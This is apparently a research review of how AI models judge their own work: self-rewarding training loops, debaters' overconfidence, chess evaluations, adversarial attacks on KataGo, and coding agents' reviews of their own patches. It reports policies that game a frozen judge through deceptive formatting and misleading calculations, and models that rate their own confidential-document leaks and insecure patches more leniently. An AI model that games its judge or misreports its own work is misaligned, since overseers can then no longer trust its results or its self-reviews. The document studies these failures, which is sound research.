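The answers improved much more than the judging. GPT-4 compared each model with its predecessor, and the newer model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7% after the first round, then won 47.7% and lost 12.5% after the second. Average answer length also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may have raised the win rates, since AI judges tend to favour long answers. However, the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts gave results in the same direction as GPT-4's. Answers to mathematics and logical reasoning questions hardly improved.

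Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because it is a form of instruction-following, so practice at answering carries over. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only as a judge agreed with human preferences on 66.5% of test pairs, compared with 68.3% for one that also learned to answer the prompts. But when the researchers added more examples of good answers from another part of the dataset, the model answered much better and judged slightly worse, at 67.8%. The judging labels in this experiment came from people, so it tests whether learning to answer improves judging, not whether a model judges better after learning from its own verdicts.

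### Judging the judgements

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model directly on judging only at the start. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added this training to the loop itself. The model, Llama 3 8B, scores each answer 11 times and writes out its reasons. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose scores vary most. The model then compares its judgements of that answer, two at a time, and picks the one it considers more accurate. The best- and worst-ranked judgements form a DPO pair, which trains the model's judging just as pairs of answers train its writing. This loop also began with Yuan and colleagues' human-ranked judging examples.

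On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds. GPT-4 picked the winners, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length. The ordinary self-rewarding loop, with the same safeguards against long answers, reached 35.5%, so judging the judgements added about four points.

Agreement with human rankings followed a different course:

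| Training so far | Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Self-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judging examples | 65.1% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After judging examples | 78.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| One round of the loop | 80.4% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Two rounds | 81.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Three rounds | – | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Four rounds | – | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The first column comes from Yuan and colleagues and the others from the Meta-Rewarding study. The two studies may treat ties differently, so the trends are more informative than the absolute values. After four rounds of Meta-Rewarding, the model agreed with people about as often as it had before the first round, although its answers won far more comparisons. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as improvement that slows in later rounds, but in these figures agreement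 rises and then falls.

The researchers attribute this to the judge adapting to the model's own answers and becoming less suited to human-written ones. They also tested the judge on model-written answers by having it pick the best and worst of seven. GPT-4 agreed with its choice 61.7% of the time before the loop and 64.5% after four rounds. The gain is modest, and the ordinary loop reached 64.4% without any training on judgements.

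The result was weak partly because the model learned a bad rule for comparing judgements. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. As scores get closer to the maximum, good and excellent answers become hard to tell apart, so the model has less to learn from. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two rounds.

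### Two opinions inside one model

There are two ways to get a ranking of answers from a model trained by DPO. We can ask the model which of two answers is better, or we can compute the reward $\hat r$ of each and compare. Under DPO's formula, $\hat r$ depends on how much more probable an answer has become since training began. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods while running a self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B. The methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

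This limits their average accuracy. Whenever the two methods disagree about which answer is better, exactly one is right. If they disagree on half the pairs and are both right on all the others, their average accuracy is 75%, and any mistake they share lowers it. Zhou and colleagues also tested the prompted judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels. It was right about 50% of the time for the basic Mistral model and 60% for a version already trained to follow instructions.

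On pairs from the previous round, $\hat r$ mostly reproduces the labels the model has just learned, so disagreement there mainly means that the current judge would reverse many of its predecessor's verdicts. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the judge has improved, which would make the old labels wrong, or is still unreliable.

To fix this, Zhou and colleagues train the two methods to agree. When one is more than 70% confident, an extra term in the training objective pulls the other towards it, and DPO uses only pairs on which both give the same verdict. Over three rounds, the basic model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. With the ordinary loop, it ended at 10.7%.

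GPT-4 also scored these comparisons, and the length correction removed nearly all of the instruction-trained Mistral's gain in the ordinary loop. Its raw win rate rose from 16% to 28% while its answers nearly doubled in length. With the correction, its win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

The evidence on judging is harder to interpret. On RewardBench, verdicts on which both methods agreed were more accurate than either method's verdicts alone. For the instruction-trained model, the accuracy of these shared verdicts rose over the rounds with the remedy and fell without it. But Zhou and colleagues left out pairs for which a method gave no usable verdict, so the figures cover different sets of pairs, and a judge can look more accurate if it gives no usable verdict on hard pairs.

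### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, went further and rewarded the judge for agreeing with itself. Their model, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, with the answers' order swapped in half the comparisons. The share of comparisons that an answer wins is its reward and determines its rank. The judge earns +1 for each verdict that matches the resulting ranking and −1 for each that contradicts it.

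During training, the judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of its verdicts that matched the ranking rose from about 73% to 80%. Ou and colleagues call the 80% an accuracy "in terms of global consistency", but they don't report testing the judge against human rankings.

The answers did improve, at least according to GPT-4. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the judge's reward, it reached only 54.5%. The researchers also reran the two older loops on the same model without the human-ranked examples. Self-Rewarding never rose above its starting point, and Meta-Rewarding peaked at 54.7% after one round, then fell to 52.5% by the fourth.

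A small calculation shows how rewarding agreement can make a judge worse. Suppose a judge faces two kinds of pair equally often. On easy pairs it picks the better answer 90% of the time, and on deceptive pairs, where the worse answer looks more polished, 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 65%. If training rewards the majority verdict on each pair until the judge always gives it, the judge will be right on every easy pair and wrong on every deceptive one:

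| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy pairs | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on deceptive pairs | 40% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 50% |
| Chance that two verdicts on the same pair agree | 67% | 100% |

With fewer deceptive pairs, training a model on its own verdicts would raise accuracy. The training removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Both effects raise agreement, so a rise in agreement can't show which effect is larger.

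*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the loop in which this is easy to see. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already assigns to it:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%, training on this reward favours the right answer, but if the probabilities are reversed, it favours the wrong one. This is a simplification, because a prompted judge doesn't just report probabilities. However, a judge that shares the model's beliefs is likely to have a similar bias.

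### When is checking easier than answering?

The best argument for self-judging is that a model may be able to recognise a correct answer that it would struggle to find. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap. It is large in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is $(7 \times 3) - 2$. Using all four numbers once with the four basic operations gives 7,680 possible expressions, although many are equivalent. Checking one takes three steps of arithmetic.

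In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested their method, also known as RLSR, by training Qwen 2.5 7B to solve Countdown puzzles while a frozen copy of the same model marked each solution correct or incorrect. With the most explicit of four marking prompts, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers. With the other three, it learned to get wrong solutions accepted through deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, so its reward from the judge rose while its real performance suffered. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured a similar collapse on school mathematics.

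That success depended on having a program that can check Countdown solutions. With it, Simonds and colleagues could measure false positives and revise their prompt to reduce them. On a task without such a program, all four prompts might have looked equally good as the judge's approval rose.

Integrals are also much harder to solve than to check. Finding $\int x e^x\,dx$ takes some technique, but anyone who can differentiate can confirm that $(x-1)e^x$ is a solution, because its derivative is $e^x + (x-1)e^x = xe^x$. On a set of simple integrals, the frozen judge accepted about 10% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of right ones, and the policy still improved. At those rates, a right solution earns the reward about 90% of the time and a wrong one about 10% of the time, so training favours right solutions. This works only while the errors are scattered. If the judge always accepts one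 kind of wrong solution, the policy can learn to produce that kind, which would push the false-positive rate above 10%. The judge's false-positive rate did rise gradually during training.

Simonds and colleagues then let the model write its own practice problems as well. It reached 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, before levelling off. They report this as an 8% improvement and suspect that the frozen judge limited further progress. In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that was better than it at these problems. GPT-4o scored 42%, while the other model rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as its judge. The final solutions were scored with software and by hand, not by an AI judge.

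The gap shrinks when answering and checking depend on the same knowledge. If a model has wrongly learned that Jacob Zuma is president of South Africa, it will give that answer and then mark it correct. Decisions in a contest often have this problem. An agent buying a car can easily check that the price is below its limit, but to judge whether it should have held out for $500 less, it has to estimate what the seller would have accepted, which is the same estimate it needed to bargain. Similarly, checking a call in poker means working out which hands the opponent is likely to hold, which was also the main step in deciding to call. A self-judging agent may therefore catch broken rules and bad arithmetic much more reliably than poor strategy.

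### Judges that change during training

A frozen judge can limit how much the policy improves, but *What Is Missing* (2026) suggests that a judge that changes along with the policy may give unstable feedback, because every change in the policy also changes the standard. The quality of the answers won't necessarily reveal a problem with the judging. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), for example, a small model trained on its own judgements answered almost as well as models trained on the judgements of much larger ones, but this comparison doesn't show whether its judging improved.

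*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) directly tested a judge that changes during training. A small Gemma 4 model from Google wrote eight arguments about each moral dilemma and compared all 28 pairs in both orders, with the latest version of the model judging at every step. Before and after training, the model also judged 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, with human ratings as the reference.

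Training did not make the model a more accurate judge. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. But the share of pairs it could not decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mainly because swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference more often.

The same training made the model more consistent when it answered moral questions itself. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a multiple-choice test about the morals of fables, which needs no AI judge. The researchers trained each version of this small model only once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. They still show that a model's consistency can improve in one role and get worse in another.

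In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the judge improved without learning from its own verdicts. One model sets tasks that a second model will find difficult, the second tries to solve them, and a third, the judge, scores the solutions. The judge's training labels depend on how each answer was produced. The solver's answer counts as better than the task-setter's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks also counts as better than one written in a single attempt.

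These assumptions were not always right. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round comparisons. That share rose above half from the fourth round on, and later reached 70% to 80%. The model's agreement with the other kind of label fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became harder.

Training on these labels nevertheless improved the judge's performance on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark for reward models. A solver trained with a frozen judge kept pace with one trained with the updated judge for three rounds and then levelled off, while the other was still improving after ten. The solver with the frozen judge finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks, where AI judges do much of the scoring.

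However, the judge began as an existing reward model that was already good at comparing answers. J-Zero therefore shows that a strong judge can improve without new human labels, but not that a model can become a good judge from its own opinions alone. Real outcomes, such as won games and passed tests, are another source of labels that don't depend on the judge's verdicts.

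## Do agents know whether they are winning?

A contest offers a simple test of self-judgement because it ends in a result. Researchers can pause the game, ask a player for its chance of winning, and compare the answer with the result. They have tried this with language models in debates, and have asked them similar questions about chess and card games. Programs that play Go estimate their chance of winning whenever they choose a move, so researchers don't need to ask.

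### When both debaters expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen had ten language models debate six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one condition, two different models debated each other. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself, either with no further information, with a prompt stating that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, or with each side's estimates visible to the other.

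| Condition | Average after first speech | Average after last speech | Two sides' closing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 166.6% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 150.4% |
| Identical copies, told 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 114.2% |

Confidence also rose when the copies could see each other's estimates.

In 60 debates between different models, the debaters' closing forecasts of their own chance of winning averaged 83%, whereas calibrated debaters would average 50%. Both sides finished at 75% or higher in 37 of these debates (61.7%).

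Some individual forecasts may have been right, since a strong model facing a weak one should expect to win. But its opponent should expect to lose, so the average should still be 50%. Hidden information doesn't explain the excess either. The two sides write their speeches for each round at the same time, so neither has read the other's latest speech when it estimates its chances, but the effects should balance out over many debates, as with hidden cards in poker.

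When a model debates a copy of itself, neither side is stronger, yet these forecasts were also too high. Copies told that their chance of winning was 50% may have repeated that number in their forecast after the first speech, so the later rise to 57.1% is more informative. By the last round, a copy has read two of its opponent's speeches and can have good reason to move away from 50%, because one side may be clearly ahead. That evidence should raise one side's forecast and lower the other's. Instead, the average forecast rose by 7.1 points, compared with 11.1 for copies that weren't told their chance.

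Two opponents can't both become more likely to win, but two models working toward a shared answer can both be right to grow more confident, because agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discuss a question about cause and effect until they agree on an answer. The paper reports that their confidence increased sharply once they agreed, and that a model persuaded to change its answer often became more confident than before. In 577 cases, discussion corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer.

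### Human debaters

Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an average forecast of about 65% for them, close to the copies' 64.1% after one speech and well below the 83.3% that different models reached by the end. The human figure comes from research on American college debaters. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* compared their predictions with their results and found that experience made the predictions more accurate but did not remove the overconfidence.

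An agent can get better at telling its wins from its losses while its average confidence stays too high. Suppose a debater who wins half her debates forecasts a 75% chance of winning before each one, and later learns to forecast 90% before her wins and 60% before her losses. Her average forecast is still 75%, but her Brier score has improved from 0.31 to 0.19.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports a field experiment that isolates one possible cause of the overconfidence. It surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Respondents estimated the probability that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates going on in other rooms, so the question excluded the debaters' own skill. Prizes depended on a scoring rule similar to the Brier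 score, so an honest answer gave the best chance of winning one.

Just before the debate, people assigned to propose the motion rated that side's chances about 6 points higher than people assigned to oppose it. After an hour of hearing both cases, the gap was about 8 points, so the two groups' confidence in their own sides added up to roughly 106% before the debate and 108% after it. Preparing a case was enough to make it seem stronger, and a prize ten times as large had no clear effect on this.

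Language models might have a similar bias, since a debater gives its estimate right after writing a one-sided speech. If so, a copy that has read the debate but written none of it should give a lower estimate. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs favoured their assigned side received higher marks. Overconfidence may therefore help people win, in which case a reward for winning debates would not remove it and could make it worse.

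That is a hypothesis about training, and the debate study can't test it. Prasad and Nguyen measured ten finished models and found them overconfident. They did not compare any model before and after training on AI feedback, so their results don't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence.

### Reading a chess position

In chess, researchers don't have to wait for a result, because a strong engine can evaluate any position. Engines usually give a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, where +100 means that White is about a pawn better. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) gives the formula that the chess site Lichess uses to turn this score into a chance of winning, which simplifies to

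$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,\text{cp}}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, +100 gives 59%, +300 gives 75% and +1,000 gives 97.5%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared centipawn scores from six language models with those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average error, 330 centipawns, and Grok 4.1 Fast the largest, 736. In a level position, overestimating White's position by 330 centipawns raises White's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 77%. When White is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same error raises it only from 97.5% to 99.3%, so these averages don't convert directly into errors in the chance of winning.

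Many of the test positions were also unlike normal chess, because the researchers reached them by random moves and, in one set, then removed all the pawns. In positions from the first ten moves of real games, the two best models were off by 112 and 114 centipawns, or about 10 percentage points in a level position. But most openings are fairly level, so a model could do quite well on this set by calling every position level.

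One test needs no chess engine and works like adding up two debaters' forecasts. If we swap the colours of all the pieces, flip the board and change whose turn it is, White's advantage becomes Black's, so a model's scores for the two positions, both from White's point of view, should add up to zero. If a model gives White +150 centipawns before the swap and +50 after it, those scores correspond to chances of 63% and 55%, so it has given the two armies about 118% between them. On average, the sum was 199 centipawns away from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 217 for GPT-5.1 and 786 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

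Some of the errors came from misreading the board, and an agent that has the pieces in the wrong places can't judge its chances, however well it understands chess. The researchers also rotated the pawnless positions by 180 degrees, which doesn't change who is winning. No model scored the original and rotated positions within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected the rotated position on the grounds that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one.

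The six models date from late 2025, and five of them answered without first reasoning step by step. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason first and ranked fifth in accuracy. Hu and colleagues did not train the models or have them play, so the errors are not evidence about playing strength or AI feedback.

### Playing well and judging well

To measure playing strength, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) had several models play 32 games each against eight engines. Queen, a language model built for chess, was rated more than 600 points above Sol and more than 450 above Gemini, two general-purpose models running at high reasoning effort. These gaps correspond to expected win rates for Queen of 97.4% against Sol and 94.6% against Gemini.

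A rating like this doesn't show whether a model can detect that it is losing. If a model overrates its own position by 300 centipawns every time, the ranking of its moves doesn't change. It plays exactly as well as it would without the error, but regularly scores lost positions as if it were ahead.

Comparing a model's strength with its evaluations requires measuring both on the same model, because combining results from different papers is unreliable. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. Those five used such different opponents and methods that their ratings can't fairly be compared.

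*ChessQA* (Hu et al., 2025), a set of tests of chess understanding, measures how well models evaluate positions separately from how well they play. For each position, the model chooses from five scores between −400 and +400 centipawns. Under the Lichess formula, these correspond to winning chances of 19%, 32%, 50%, 68% and 81%, so the model only has to tell "slightly better" from "winning". *ChessQA* reports persistent weaknesses in all five of its categories, including position evaluation.

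### Hidden cards and new games

In poker, a player's chance of winning depends on cards they can't see and on what their opponent will do. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker with two jacks, two queens and two kings. When they gave a model the same situation repeatedly, its estimate of how likely the opponent was to take a given action could range from 10% to 90%.

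An error of that size can reverse a decision. For example, a bluff might win two chips if the opponent folds and lose two otherwise. It would lose 1.6 chips on average if the opponent folds 10% of the time, and gain 1.6 if the opponent folds 90% of the time. The model might therefore rate the same bluff as terrible or excellent, depending on which estimate it produced.

"Winning" in poker can also mean winning more games or winning more chips, and a forecast needs to specify which. In tests against six styles of opponent, a plain language model won 45.8% of its games and gained 0.78 chips per game. ReTA, an agent that reasons several moves ahead, won 58.1% but gained only 0.38 chips per game. An agent that judged its play by how often it won would prefer the less profitable strategy. Chen and colleagues did not train any of the language models, and their figures cover opponents' behaviour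 and results, not the agents' forecasts of their own success.

Researchers can also test a player's beliefs about hidden information when the player acts on them. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports miscalibrated beliefs in a game with captures and checks how often a model's high-confidence beliefs are correct when it makes a capture. The largest sample, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, has 62 such captures in 80 games. If the true rate of correct beliefs were 80%, chance alone could move the measured rate by 10 points in either direction, so small differences between models would mean little.

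Another drawback of testing models on familiar games is that they may have read a great deal about them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) avoided this by asking language models to predict the payoffs of 121 new games. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, came closer to the theoretically optimal values than the models without such reasoning, but was still some way off. The models were judging the games rather than their own chances as players.

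### How a Go program estimates its chances

Go programs are a useful contrast because they learn to forecast from game results, without an AI judge. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

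KataGo's neural network has a policy output, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value output $v$, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo plays against itself, and training then compares $v$ at each position with the final result $z$, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\big[z \log v + (1-z)\log(1-v)\big]$$

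If KataGo wins 70% of games from a certain kind of position, the average loss is lowest at $v = 0.7$, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $v = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $v = 0.9$. Extreme overconfidence can produce a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a forecast of 99% before a defeat. Training therefore pushes the value output towards the true frequency of wins, much as the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest.

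Before it moves, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, applies the network to each position it reaches, and combines the estimates. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits usually produce stronger play and better evaluations.

The value output is still trained to predict how often KataGo wins against itself. If an opponent plays in a way that KataGo never would, the game can reach positions about which training provided little or no information.

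### Confidence before a collapse

Wang and colleagues looked for such positions by training other programs, called adversaries, to beat a fixed version of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

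They trained a second adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than the best human professionals. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs.

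KataGo's win estimates gave almost no warning of its losses. For most of a typical game, its estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. In some games the estimate fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. It also had a value output, but it had learned from games against KataGo, so circular groups came up regularly in its training.

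More search helped but did not solve the problem. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

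In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the circular attack was under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It used a slightly different form of the circular attack to win 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

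The new attack needed more computing power for each gain in win rate than the original had, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make such attacks require too much computing power to be practical. But the developers had added examples of a known weakness to KataGo's training, and a small variation on that weakness was enough to make it vulnerable again.

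### What the comparison can say about training

KataGo and the debaters differ in too many ways for this evidence to show that game results teach good self-judgement and AI feedback does not. KataGo has a dedicated forecasting output, which learned from the results of a huge number of Go games. The debaters had to express their chances in words, a judge picked the winner, and nobody had trained them to forecast the judge's verdicts. Any of these differences could explain why the debaters were overconfident in ordinary debates while KataGo failed so badly only against unusual opponents.

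KataGo shows that learning from real results is not enough to make an agent's confidence reliable everywhere. An agent that forecasts accurately against copies of itself may be badly wrong against a rival that plays differently, and an AI judge's verdicts would not remove that risk. To find out what AI feedback adds, researchers would have to collect the same model's forecasts before and after training on it, against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents.

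## Do agents recognise when their own work has failed?

Unlike players in a contest, who can both see the result, a coding agent usually gets no signal of whether it succeeded. It changes a program and stops, and someone else finds out whether the change works. Researchers can then ask whether the agent, or another copy of the same model, could have judged this correctly.

Most of the tasks are in programming, with some in robotics and mathematics, and none involves an opponent. Like the debate study, this research tested only finished models, so it can't show whether training on AI feedback causes the errors.

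### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt succeeds if it passes hidden tests. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success.

The second agent gave estimates before the work began, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and after reviewing the finished patch (a set of changes to a program). It could read the project's files but not change them, so it could not attempt the task itself.

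| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The models' estimates after the work were too high by 38, 55 and 34 points. Like the debaters, nearly all of whom expected to win, the models were overconfident whatever the outcome. Always predicting each model's success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The reviews of finished patches scored much worse, at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36.

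Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, cite an audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken, for example because of misleading instructions. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and no agent passed any of them, the success rates on the other 70 would be 50%, 31% and 39%, still well below the average estimates.

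The agents' confidence after the work was also a poor guide to which attempts had succeeded, with AUROCs only slightly better than chance. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports a similar AUROC, 0.57, for a coding agent's stated confidence on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

### Why a finished patch may mislead

In all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before the work than for reviews made after it, even though only the reviewer had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention to how sensible it looks and away from what makes the task difficult.

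One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine without being able to look it up. The finished patch contained a name that looked right, and the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

The example fits the explanation, but the statistical evidence is weak. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Each model's two intervals largely overlap. AUROC fell for all three models, but three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch did not clearly help than that it did harm.

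Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. The other two models' averages also fell. The drops were about as large in attempts that went on to succeed as in attempts that failed, perhaps because unfinished work looks worse the closer it gets to the deadline. A drop in confidence was therefore little use as a warning. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

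### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for reviewing finished patches. They told the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch would mishandle, before asking it for a probability.

In one task, a patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

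Average estimates fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. When most attempts fail, any prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, even if the reviewer has learned nothing about the particular patch. A prompt that helps the reviewer find real faults should lower the estimates for failed patches more than those for successful ones:

| | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
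|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt only made the reviewer more pessimistic. Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate forecasts by fitting a curve to known results, reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the prompt reduced it only to 0.30. But rescaling doesn't change how the forecasts are ranked, and with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated forecasts probably all lie fairly close to 35%, much like Agent A's identical forecasts.

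For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have helped the reviewer tell good patches from bad ones. But with only 22 and 27 successes, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The reviews also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23.

Agreement between models was also an unreliable check. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

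### The same action in a different place

The reviewer in that study started a new conversation. People who use coding agents often ask the agent to check its work in the same conversation where it did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this can lead the agent to judge its work more leniently.

A conversation with a language model consists of alternating turns, some belonging to the user and some to the model. Khullar and colleagues presented actions for rating in three ways:

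1. **Baseline:** in a new conversation, the user's turn contains the action and asks for a rating.
2. **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
3. **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The study also varied whether the model rating an action had actually produced it. It covered ten models and several kinds of action, including code patches, replies to scam emails and leaks of confidential documents.

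Models scored code patches for correctness, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it scored the failing patch above the working one in about 1% of pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition (about 8% of pairs ranked wrongly) and 0.89 in the same-turn condition (about 11%). Most of the change came from higher scores for failing patches.

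The model judged its own patches almost perfectly in a new conversation, so it was able to detect the faults. When the patches came from a different model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all the formats. The drop therefore required both the patches' position in the conversation and the model having actually written them.

The drop may be larger or smaller on other tasks. An AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary patch reviews, so these patches must have been much easier to judge. The paper's text and one of its captions also name different models as the rater.

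Other tests produced larger changes. In one, the researchers hid comments encouraging insecure code in a program and kept only the patches that followed those comments. The model was up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason more before giving its rating did not consistently help.

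Explicitly telling the model who had written a patch had little effect on its rating. In a new conversation, the average rating typically differed by less than half a point out of ten whether the model was told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it.

The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task. When rating the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher if the essays were presented as their own. Still, the results suggest copying work into a new conversation before asking a model to judge it. They also suggest that a developer who tests an AI judge only on other models' work may overestimate how well it will judge its own.

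### Favouring one's own text

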